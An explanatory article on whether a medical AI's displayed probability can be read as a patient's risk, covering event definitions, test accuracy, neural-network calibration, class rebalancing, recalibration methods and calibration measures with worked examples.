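# Can a Medical AI's Probability Be Read as a Patient's Risk? Calibration, Event Burden and Treatment Thresholds

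## What the percentage on the screen refers to

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns the probability of a medical event. Doctors had such models long before machine learning. The Framingham score for heart disease and the Gail model for breast cancer, for example, require little more than a few answers and measurements. Newer models use a neural network or another learned program to calculate the probability from an X-ray, a heart tracing or a whole hospital record. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for reporting such studies, says that researchers publish thousands of prediction models a year.

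Whatever the model, its raw output is a score between 0 and 1. The score becomes a predicted risk only when someone presents it as the probability of a stated event, in a stated population, within a stated time. Software tends to display both as percentages, so they look the same on a screen.

A hospital monitor might show "sepsis 20%" (sepsis is the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection). One doctor may take this as a one-in-five chance that the patient is septic now, and another as the chance that sepsis will set in before the next morning or before discharge. A steady risk of 1% an hour adds up to about 21% over a day (1 − 0.99²⁴), so the monitor could correctly show 1% or 21% for the same patient, depending on the time period its developers chose.

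### Event, horizon, population, unit

A percentage has no definite meaning until the time horizon, event, population and unit are specified. The unit is whatever receives a single number, which may be a short window of a recording, an examination or a patient. Three devices on the American market show how much the meaning of a percentage depends on these details.

Allix5, which Clairity makes and sells as Clairity Breast, estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a screening mammogram. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* covered its first clinical use at a Boston hospital. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) specified all four items when it authorised the program. The event is developing breast cancer or receiving a diagnosis of it. The horizon is five years from the mammogram. The population is patients with no known breast cancer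 when they come for screening, and the unit is one mammogram of both breasts. The FDA also limited the program to certain two-dimensional images from two Hologic mammography systems, which narrows the population further. A woman who gets a score of 3% can read it as a claim that, of 100 women like her with the same score, about three will have breast cancer within five years. Whether that claim is true depends on the program's calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and what then happens.

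The second device, from the company Anumana, looks for a weak heart pump in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The event is a left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) of 40% or less, which means the main chamber pushes out at most 40% of its blood with each beat. The unit is ten seconds of one ECG, and the horizon is the present. The intended population is adults at risk of heart failure, but the clearance file from FDA (2023) describes a validation study on 16,000 adults who had all had a heart ultrasound within 30 days after the ECG. People mostly get a heart ultrasound because a doctor suspects a problem, so the study's frequencies describe people already referred for one. A family doctor who runs the software on a wider group has a different population. The clinician never sees a percentage. In the file for the updated version, FDA (2025) lists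 the possible outputs as "Low LVEF Detected", "Low LVEF Not Detected" and "Error".

The third device, Ceribell's Clarity, reads brain waves (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) from a headband and does show a percentage, but that percentage is a seizure burden. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the proportion of a rolling five-minute period with seizure activity, updated every ten seconds. According to the review *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus*, the software classifies ten-second windows, so a burden of 90% means seizure activity in 27 of the last 30 windows, or four and a half minutes. The software notifies staff when the burden reaches 10%, 50% or 90%, judging by the categories in the FDA (2025) clearance file. A reading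 of 50% means that the software classified half of the last five minutes as seizure activity, but a nurse could misread it as an even chance of a seizure. Event burdens like this are not risks, although they depend on the software's uncertain classification of each window.

Most of this should be easy to look up. In their checklist, Collins and colleagues ask researchers to describe the target population and define the outcome and time horizon, including how and when they assessed the outcome. The checklist has no separate entry for the unit each prediction applies to, because it treats the participant as the unit throughout. That is reasonable for a model that gives each patient one number, but less reasonable for one that divides a night's recording into thousands of segments.

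### A condition now, or an event later

Collins and colleagues divide prediction models into diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present, and prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur. In plainer terms, these tasks are detection and prediction.

The ECG model detects a condition that is already present or absent. When the tracing ends, the patient's ejection fraction is either above 40% or not, and an ultrasound the same afternoon would show which. If a doctor puts the probability that the heart is pumping weakly at 30%, that number describes what the doctor knows about a fact that is already settled. The mammogram model predicts a future diagnosis. On the day of the mammogram, no test could settle whether the woman will have a cancer diagnosis four years later, because part of what decides it has not happened yet.

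A doctor can resolve a doubtful detection with another test, and the ECG device's label accordingly describes a positive result as a possible reason for further evaluation. With a five-year risk, the doctor can only look more often or try to prevent the disease, because no test can show now whether it will develop. FDA notes that a wrong risk estimate could lead to patients receiving extra imaging or preventive measures they don't need, or missing those they do.

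It also changes how long it takes to check the numbers. Anumana could compare its outputs with ultrasounds already in the hospital files. Checking a five-year risk takes five years of follow-up, during which some women move away, die of something else or start preventive treatment. For devices like Allix5, FDA requires a validation plan that adjusts for censoring, which means knowing only that a disease began before or after a certain date.

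Real devices slightly blur the distinction between present and future disease. The ECG study allowed up to 30 days between the tracing and the ultrasound, long enough for a patient to have a heart attack in between. Women qualify for the mammogram score if they have no *known* cancer, so a small tumour that the radiologist misses and somebody finds a year later would seem to count as a future event. Even so, a 3% five-year risk does not mean a 3% chance of cancer today. FDA explicitly ruled out using the program to detect cancer and said the radiologist should finish interpreting the mammogram before considering the score.

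Even when a fact is already settled, someone has to establish it. An ultrasound measurement does this reasonably well for the ejection fraction, but for seizures the reference is the opinion of experts reading the same EEG as the model. Alsherbini and colleagues had five specialists read 604 EEGs for electrographic status epilepticus, a prolonged or near-continuous seizure state, and then took the majority verdict of every possible panel of three. Depending on the panel, the majority identified the condition in between 4 and 18 of the recordings. A detection probability based on such labels is at best the probability that a particular panel would apply the label.

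### One thousand patients

The ECG study also provides real figures to illustrate the terms used for test accuracy. The software rejected 2,040 records for poor quality, leaving 13,960, and 1,096 of those patients had a weak pump. The table scales the results to 1,000 patients and rounds them. The two columns of scores are invented because the device does not display scores.

| Result on the screen | Score (invented) | Same score, halved | Weak pump | No weak pump | All |
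|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low LVEF detected | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67 | 151 | 218 |
| Low LVEF not detected | 0.03 | 0.015 | 12 | 770 | 782 |
| All patients | | | 79 | 921 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of people who have the condition, here 79 in 1,000, or 7.9%. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, 67 of 79, or about 85%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, 770 of 921, or about 84%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition, 67 of 218, or 31%.

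People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. In the table, the software detects 85% of people with weak hearts, yet more than two thirds of its alarms are false, because the 921 people without the condition produce more alarms than the 79 people with it. The share of false alarms rises as the condition becomes rarer. At a prevalence of 2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 17 true alarms and about 161 false ones per 1,000 people, for a positive predictive value of roughly 10%.

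Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups of patients. In the study, prevalence was above 17% among patients with a history of heart failure, a heart attack or surgery to restore the heart's blood supply. Sensitivity was higher in those patients than in the rest, specificity was lower, and the positive predictive value was above 35%. What a positive result means therefore depends on who took the test, even when the software runs identically on everyone.

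All of these measures except prevalence need a cut-off between flagged and not flagged. The usual measure of discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks people with the event above people without it, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which needs no cut-off. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the event than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

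The table gives 79 × 921 = 72,759 pairs of one patient with a weak pump and one without. The patient with the weak pump has the higher score in 67 × 770 = 51,590 of these pairs and the lower score in 12 × 151 = 1,812. The remaining 19,357 pairs are ties, which by convention count half, so the result is (51,590 + 9,678.5) / 72,759, or 0.84.

Halving every score lowers the upper group from 0.60 to 0.30 and the lower group from 0.03 to 0.015. The AUC is still 0.84, because every pair keeps its order and every tie stays a tie, so it can't show which set of scores matches the patients better. Of the 218 people in the upper group, 31% have a weak pump, so 0.60 is nearly double the true rate and 0.30 is about right. In the lower group, 12 of 782 people have one, which is 1.5% and also fits the halved score.

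Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this further with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC in their data was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then have an estimated risk too low for advanced surgery.

### Ranking, frequency and the single patient

A reading of 20% on a doctor's screen can be meant as any of three claims: that this patient is at higher risk than one who scores 10%, that 20 of every 100 patients with this score have the event, or that this patient's own risk is 20%. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

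Ranking is the easiest to support. Researchers need only the scores of patients with the event and patients without it, and they can choose the proportion of each. If Anumana had tested its software on 500 people with weakly pumping hearts and 500 without, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the AUC would not have changed.

The frequency claim would not survive that design. In a half-and-half sample about 84% of the alarms would be correct, against 31% in the actual study, and neither figure would tell a clinic with a prevalence of 2% what to expect. To support a statement of the form "so many in 100", researchers have to follow people who resemble the ones the model will meet, in their natural proportions, and count events at each level of predicted risk. (Good frequencies do not guarantee good ranking, either. A program that printed 7.9% for every patient in the study would be right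 about the group and no help in deciding whom to send for an ultrasound.)

Patients naturally hear the percentage as a claim about their own risk, which is the claim with the weakest support. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's estimate as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. That group is the estimate's reference class, and every patient belongs to many possible reference classes. Suppose a mammogram model gives each of 1,000 women a 3% risk of developing breast cancer within five years, and 30 of them do develop it, so the model is calibrated for these women. Suppose also that 8 of the 30 cancers occur among the 100 women who have a mother and a sister with the disease. A woman with that family history then belongs to both a group with a 3% risk and a smaller group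 with an 8% risk.

Barreñada and colleagues conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. Even if they did, it would be hard in practice to show that the 3% was *her* risk. A calibration study of the mammogram model would have found nothing wrong with the 3%, but someone would also have to show that no other obtainable fact about her would change the number much, and that another competent team building its own model would have produced a similar number.

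## How a neural network's score becomes a probability, or fails to

Whatever percentage a neural network prints, it starts as one number at the end of a long calculation. The network passes an image, a heart tracing or a list of measurements through many layers of multiplication and addition, and its last layer produces a *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. For a yes-or-no question, the software turns the logit *z* into a score with the sigmoid function:

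score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to a score of 0.50, a logit of 2 to 0.88 and a logit of −3 to 0.047. The logit is the natural logarithm of the score's odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. Odds are the number of people who have the event divided by the number who do not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Because the logit is a logarithm, adding a constant to every logit multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor.

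When there are several possible answers, the network produces one logit for each. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the scores add up to 1. With two answers, softmax gives the same result as a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits.

Neither formula contains any information about patients. Even a network with random weights produces scores between 0 and 1, so any match between the scores and real frequencies has to come from training.

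### What training rewards

During training, a program compares each score with what happened to the patient and adjusts the network to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which for a score p is −ln(p) if the patient had the event and −ln(1 − p) if not. For a patient who did not have the event, the penalty is 0.92 at a score of 0.60 and 4.6 at a score of 0.99.

Suppose 100 patients look identical to the network and 20 of them have the event. If the network gives them all 0.20, the average cross-entropy penalty is 0.50. It rises to 0.64 for a prediction of 0.05 and to 0.69 for 0.50. Calculus can be used to show that the minimum is always at the true frequency. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) calls a loss *proper* if its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true distribution. Cross-entropy is proper, and so is the Brier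 score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0).

In principle, training pushes a network's scores towards true probabilities. But this is guaranteed only for the average over an unlimited supply of patients, and real networks train repeatedly on a limited number of them.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 categories. Its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while a much older five-layer design had no such gap. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training penalty, the cross-entropy, further only by pushing its scores closer to 0 and 1. During this phase, the cross-entropy on new photographs got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who tracked only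 accuracy would have missed the problem.

Developers often guard against overfitting by early stopping, which means they end training when the penalty on held-out data stops falling. Berta and colleagues show why this only partly works. They split the penalty into calibration error, which relabelling the scores could remove, and refinement error, which remains because people with and without the event share the same score. The two errors reach their minimums at different points in training, so stopping when their total is lowest is a compromise. They recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting the calibration afterwards. They also cite recent work in which large pre-trained models start out well calibrated but lose calibration during fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), which is how developers build many medical models.

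Newer designs can no longer be assumed to be overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found that the three newest were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly but had an expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between score and observed frequency) of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older, less accurate network.

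The pattern did not hold in medicine. On breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans, convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of an image, were better calibrated than transformers, which relate distant parts of an image directly. This was true of both old and new designs. In pathology, *PRISM* (2026) compared eight large pre-trained models and found that the rankings by AUC and by calibration agreed less as the number of labelled examples fell. A developer can't infer calibration from a network's age, type or AUC, and has to measure it on the intended task.

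### When half the training patients are ill

The failures described so far can make scores too high or too low. Changing the mix of sick and healthy people in the training data causes an error that is more predictable and often much larger.

Because many medical events are rare, developers sometimes deliberately train a network as if they were more common. If 1% of patients have a disease, a network that always predicts no disease is 99% accurate. To prevent this, developers may discard people without the disease (undersampling) or duplicate those with it (oversampling). They may also use SMOTE, a method from 2002 that creates artificial patients by interpolating between two similar real ones. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but makes errors on the rare class count more. With each of these methods, cross-entropy fits the scores to frequencies in an artificial population where the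 disease is more common than it is among real patients.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error. For a patient with findings *x*:

odds of disease given *x* = (frequency of *x* among the sick ÷ frequency of *x* among the healthy) × odds of disease in the group

Duplicating sick patients or discarding healthy ones at random changes only the last term. To correct a score, one therefore divides its odds by the class odds in training and multiplies by the true class odds:

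corrected odds = score's odds × (true class odds ÷ training class odds)

Suppose a model is trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then used in a clinic where the prevalence is 1%. The odds of being sick are 1 in the training data and 1/99 in the clinic. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9, so the corrected odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 8.3%. Counting people gives the same answer. At this score, the training data had nine sick people for every healthy one, but each healthy person represents 99 in the clinic, which makes 9 sick among 108.

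| Score after half-and-half training | True probability at 10% prevalence | True probability at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |

Such mixes turn up in practice. Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Deep Learning Classifiers for Patient-Independent Electroencephalogram Seizure Forecasting*, trained a network to distinguish the 15 minutes before a seizure from ordinary brain activity, and kept only 15 minutes of ordinary activity to match. Someone with one seizure a day spends about 1% of the day in the quarter of an hour before it, so the right-hand column of the table would apply. (The "calibrating" in their title means something else, namely further training on one or two of the patient's own seizures.)

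Recruitment can change the proportion of people with a disease even without resampling. *SweetDeep* (Henriques, Elhassar and colleagues, 2025) describes a smartwatch network for detecting type 2 diabetes, with an expected calibration error of 5.5%. Of the 285 participants, 123 had diabetes, and the researchers measured the error at that same proportion. If 10% of the watch's eventual users had diabetes, a score of 0.70 would correspond to a risk of about 26%. Even that figure is optimistic, because the researchers left out 153 people with pre-diabetes, and adjusting the odds cannot show how the network would score them.

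### A heart model that printed 28% for 9%

In *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested a network designed to detect a weak heart pump, as Anumana's device does, on 4,092 patients from three clinical sites whose data were not used in training. The mean prediction was 28.4%. If the scores were accurate probabilities, about 1,160 patients would be expected to have a weak pump, but 357 (8.72%) did.

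The model's scores were too high on average. The calibration-in-the-large, defined here as the constant added to the log-odds to correct the average, was −2.01. The calibration slope was 1.06, close to the ideal of 1, so the spread of the scores was about right. The AUC was 0.878, but it could not detect the error in the average because it measures only how well the scores rank patients.

Adding −2.01 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^(−2.01), or 0.134. A model output of 30% has odds of 0.43, which become 0.057, a probability of about 5.4%. A doctor who read the 30% as the patient's risk would have overestimated it by a factor of about 5.5.

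Ozek and colleagues attribute the shift to the oversampling and class weighting they used to raise sensitivity, but judging by their figures, these steps explain only about half of it. In the training data, 22.5% of the examples were positive, which already made the odds three times as high as in the test population, a difference of 1.11 in log-odds. Doubling the positive examples and giving them a weight of 1.52 raises the factor to 9.2, or 2.22 in log-odds, reasonably close to the 2.01 they observed. Without oversampling or weighting, the model would probably still have overestimated the risk.

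The rebalancing also helped very little. The AUC was 0.875 without oversampling and 0.874 without class weighting. Sensitivity at the fixed cut-off of 0.45 did fall, from 81% to about 75%, but lowering the cut-off would have raised it again without changing the probabilities.

### Ten datasets, the same shift

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, using the original data and then data resampled to equal class sizes by each of three methods. Resampling did not improve discrimination overall, with median changes in AUC ranging from −0.002 to −0.01. Brier scores worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

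Andersen and colleagues' results also provide a test of the odds correction. Under the formula, the log-odds from a model trained on equal classes should need a shift of ln(prevalence / (1 − prevalence)). The table compares this shift with the measured calibration intercepts for four models whose intercepts were within 0.2 of zero before resampling.

| Task and model | Share with the event | Shift from the formula | After oversampling | After undersampling | After SMOTE |
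|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in a US survey, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Blocked heart arteries, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.61 | −0.63 | −0.67 |

The results for oversampling and undersampling agree closely, though not in every case. A random forest for low blood sugar in intensive care was badly miscalibrated even on the original data, with an intercept of −2.73.

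SMOTE follows the formula less reliably because its artificial patients change what the sick group looks like as well as its size, so the first term in Bayes' theorem changes too (Liu 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*). Liu found that the odds correction repaired the scores after undersampling but not after SMOTE, when they have to be refitted to real outcomes. In Liu's five datasets, SMOTE damaged calibration only slightly and came with a small gain in AUC, but in four of them the rare class made up about a quarter of the data or more, so there was little imbalance to correct.

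Resampling the entire dataset before splitting it into training and test sets can make poorly calibrated scores look well calibrated, because the test set then has the same artificial event rate as the training set. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) estimate from a random sample of 300 applications that 37% resample before splitting.

Andersen and colleagues advise training on the original data and moving the decision threshold if sensitivity is too low. They tested rebalancing only to equal class sizes, so milder rebalancing may do less harm.

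### Refitting the scores

Recalibration leaves the network unchanged and uses data from patients kept out of training to fit a simple function that converts the network's scores into better-calibrated probabilities.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, and replaces the logit *z* with *az* + *b* before applying the sigmoid. Multiplying by *a* stretches or compresses the scores, and adding *b* shifts them all up or down. Ozek and colleagues fitted it on 3,295 patients, of whom 287 had a weak pump. In the external patients, the mean prediction fell from 28.4% to 8.6%, and the Brier score improved from 0.121 to 0.061. The AUC stayed at 0.878, and the converted cut-off flagged the same people as before. Conditions were favourable, though, because the prevalence was almost the same in the patients used for fitting (8.71%) and testing (8.72%), and both groups came from the same three health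 systems.

Temperature scaling, the standard remedy for an overconfident image classifier, divides every logit by a single fitted number *T*. Fitting only one number makes overfitting unlikely, and the method reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016. But as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, it is Platt scaling with *b* set to zero, so it cannot add a constant to the logits. A medical model trained on rebalanced data needs that shift. For the model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases and used at 1% prevalence, a score of 0.50 should become 0.01, but temperature scaling leaves it at 0.50 because its logit is 0.

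Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises, without assuming a particular curve. It sets each step at the share of people on it who had the event. This can correct irregular miscalibration that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more data because each step is estimated only from the people on it. If one of 20 people on a step had the event, the new prediction is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. Patients on the same step also get the same prediction, and these ties can slightly change the AUC.

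The number of patients needed to recalibrate a model varies. Hekler and colleagues got better results from isotonic and spline methods than from temperature scaling on ImageNet, where they had thousands of photographs for fitting, but temperature scaling was more reliable on the medical images. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) estimated how often the models' answers agreed with reference labels. In three of six deployments, 200 local labels brought the calibration error below 0.03 with nearly every method. That is encouraging for common findings, but at a prevalence of 1%, 200 patients would include only about two cases.

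Even with more data, all three methods give a sick and a healthy patient the same new score if their original scores match. They also apply the same fitted function to everyone. In the ECG study, specificity was 89% in patients under 60 and 72% in those over 75, so about 40% of the flagged younger patients had a weakly pumping heart, compared with about 24% of the flagged older ones. Platt scaling would still give a younger and an older patient with the same score the same probability.

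Flaws in the labels also carry over into the recalibrated probabilities. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods assume one correct label per case. The EEG readers' disagreement over status epilepticus shows that this assumption can fail badly.

Recalibration methods also assume that future patients resemble the ones used to fit them. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted the ImageNet photographs, every recalibration method they tried made one of the newer networks worse calibrated than it was without recalibration.

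### Percentages written by a language model

A language model such as ChatGPT can also give a patient's risk. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a softmax to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can ask whether a patient will die and read off the probability of the token for "yes", which at least has the form of a classifier's score. They can also ask for a percentage. If the model then writes "20%" as text, the softmax probability behind the 20 is the probability of *writing* 20 and doesn't directly measure the patient's risk.

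*TRIAGE* (2026) explains why training treats a model's probability of "yes" differently from a percentage the model writes out. A hospital record shows whether the patient died, so cross-entropy can act directly on the probability of "yes", but the record contains no correct percentage to compare with a written one. When the researchers asked two open models for the risk of death in 3,228 intensive-care stays, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the seven most common values made up 75% of one model's answers and 87% of the other's.

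Token probabilities aren't automatically better than the percentages a model writes. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two older open models the data of 660 hospital patients. The probabilities they read from the answer tokens were between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient. For heart failure, which 11% of the patients had, the written percentages had calibration errors of 0.59 and 0.77, against 0.10 for a conventional classifier. Errors that large are possible at 11% prevalence only if the percentages were far too high. Adding the patient's sex to the description changed the 0.77 to 0.01, which shows how unstable the percentages were.

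Newer models do better. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Thinking for the risk of a dangerous loss of blood supply after a brain haemorrhage, as a whole-number percentage. In 201 patients, 60 of whom had the complication, its AUC was between 0.70 and 0.75, depending on how many days of data it received. Two experienced intensive-care specialists scored between 0.71 and 0.76. The model's Brier score was 0.183 to 0.189, compared with 0.210 for giving every patient the average risk of 29.9%, so its percentages were somewhat informative.

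Ay and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence in each estimate, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. Repeated runs gave nearly the same percentages, but this consistency does not show that the percentages were accurate.

Developers can instead use a conventional model to calculate the risk and a language model to explain it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models put probabilities into words and found that giving them a statistical model's output did not by itself fix the calibration of their wording.

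## What calibration means and how it is measured

Suppose a model predicts only 20%, 50% or 80%. Four clinics each use it on 300 patients, 100 at each prediction, and then count how many have the disease. The figures are invented.

| Predicted risk | Cases expected | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C | Clinic D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 35 | 30 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
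| 80% | 80 | 60 | 65 | 90 | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Whether the model is calibrated in a given clinic depends on how strictly one defines calibration. Van Calster and colleagues set out four definitions, each stricter than the one before, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016). In the formulas below, p is a patient's predicted risk, Y is 1 if the patient has the event and 0 if not, and E means the average over patients.

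### Mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration

*Mean calibration* requires the average prediction to equal the share of patients with the event:

E(Y) = E(p)

The model fails this in Clinic A, where it predicted 150 cases and there were 100. It passes in the other three.

*Weak calibration* also requires the predictions to have the right spread. To check this, researchers fit a straight line on the log-odds scale,

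logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

and see whether a = 0 and b = 1. In Clinic B the total is correct, but the observed rates only run from 35% to 65% while the predictions run from 20% to 80%. The fitted b is 0.45, so the predictions are much too extreme.

*Moderate calibration* requires the prediction to be right at every level of risk:

E(Y | p = z) = z for every z

In words, 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event, and every other predicted risk likewise matches the share of patients who have the event. The model doesn't meet this standard in Clinic C, where patients with a predicted risk of 50% have the same 30% risk as patients with a predicted risk of 20%. Yet it passes the test for weak calibration perfectly, with a = 0 and b = 1. The test fits only a straight line, so it misses the curved pattern of errors in this clinic. The model predicts 20 too many cases in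 the middle group and 10 too few in each outer group, and these errors cancel out in the fit.

*Strong calibration* requires the prediction to be right for every combination x of the facts the model uses:

E(Y | x) = p(x) for every x

Clinic D passes the first three tests, but it could still fail this one. Suppose the model takes age into account, and half of the 100 patients with a prediction of 50% are over 70. If 35 of the 50 older patients (70%) and 15 of the 50 younger ones (30%) have the disease, the prediction matches the rate for the whole group but is 20 percentage points too low for the older patients and 20 points too high for the younger ones.

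Strong calibration is out of reach in practice because a model with ten predictors has far more combinations of predictor values than any study has patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call it a utopic goal. Moderate calibration is the realistic target, and it is what a doctor needs in order to say "20 in every 100 patients with this score will have the event".

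Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015) argued in a conference abstract that moderate calibration is enough to rule out harmful decisions, meaning decisions that are worse on average than treating everyone or no one. If the predictions are right at every level and doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 40%, every treated group has an actual risk above 40%. In Clinic C, the same rule would lead doctors to treat 100 patients whose actual risk is 30%.

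### Drawing the plot

A calibration plot, which machine-learning researchers call a reliability diagram, shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of events on the vertical axis. The curve of a moderately calibrated model follows the diagonal. Where the curve runs below the diagonal, the model overestimates risk. Clinic A's three points all lie below it. In Clinic B, the left-hand point is above the diagonal and the right-hand point is below it, a pattern typical of an overfitted model. From left to right, Clinic C's points lie above, below and above the diagonal.

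Calibration is harder to plot for real models because they rarely give two patients exactly the same probability. Only one patient may have a prediction of 20.3%, so researchers have to pool patients with similar predictions.

The simplest way to measure calibration is binning. A researcher sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into groups of equal size (usually ten), and plots the share of patients in each group who had the event against the group's average prediction. The plot's shape depends on where the groups are divided. When a disease is rare, the top tenth may contain predictions from 8% to 70%, and a single point can't show whether the model is well calibrated at both ends of that range.

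The alternative is a smooth curve. At each level of predicted risk, a method called loess fits a small regression to patients with similar predicted risks, giving the closest ones the most weight. Splines produce a similar curve by joining short curved pieces. Smoothing avoids hard cuts, but the analyst still has to choose how wide a range of predicted risks counts as similar. Van Calster and colleagues drew both versions for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in 894 women. The curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated the risk of cancer at nearly every level.

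Chance matters most where patients are few. In a group of 100 people whose true risk is 20%, the share who have the event will usually fall between 12% and 28%. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to between 17.5% and 22.5%. The manual for CalibrationCurves, a free program hosted on CRAN (the software archive for the statistical language R), includes an example with 500 simulated patients. At a predicted risk of 0.6%, the 95% confidence band runs from 0% to 18%. The plot therefore gives almost no information about the model at that level, even though the smooth curve is at 5%, about eight times the prediction. Neither end of a calibration curve can be trusted without checking the confidence band and a histogram of the predictions under the plot.

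*Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (Sadatsafavi and Petkau, 2023) describes a method that uses neither bins nor smoothing. It sorts patients by predicted risk and keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction. If the model is calibrated, the total fluctuates randomly around zero. In Clinic C, the total is +10 after the patients predicted at 20%, −10 after those predicted at 50%, and 0 at the end. The total's greatest distance from zero is the basis of C\*, a newer measure that *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) lists beside the established ones. In Sadatsafavi and Petkau's simulations, a standard test based on the intercept and slope could easily miss curved errors like those in Clinic C.

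### The usual measures, worked out

Most studies summarise calibration in one or more numbers. For the four clinics, they come out as follows.

| Measure | Ideal | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C | Clinic D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0 |
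| Integrated calibration index | 0 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| AUC, for comparison | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The *observed-to-expected ratio* (O:E) is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimated risk. In Clinic A, the ratio is 100/150, or 0.67. For ADNEX it was 1.23, because 434 women had cancer and the model's predictions added up to about 353.

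*Calibration-in-the-large* expresses the same error as a constant to add to the log-odds. Adding Clinic A's constant of −0.90 multiplies all the odds by 0.41. Predictions of 20%, 50% and 80% become 9%, 29% and 62%, close to the observed rates.

The *calibration slope* is the b in the formula for weak calibration. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. A model's intercept and slope can both be off. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model for blocked heart arteries that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when tested on 4,888 Austrian patients.

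*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between prediction and observed rate across bins, weighted by the number of patients in each:

ECE = Σ (patients in bin ÷ all patients) × |observed share − average prediction|

In Clinic C, with one bin for each prediction, that is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10)/3 = 0.133.

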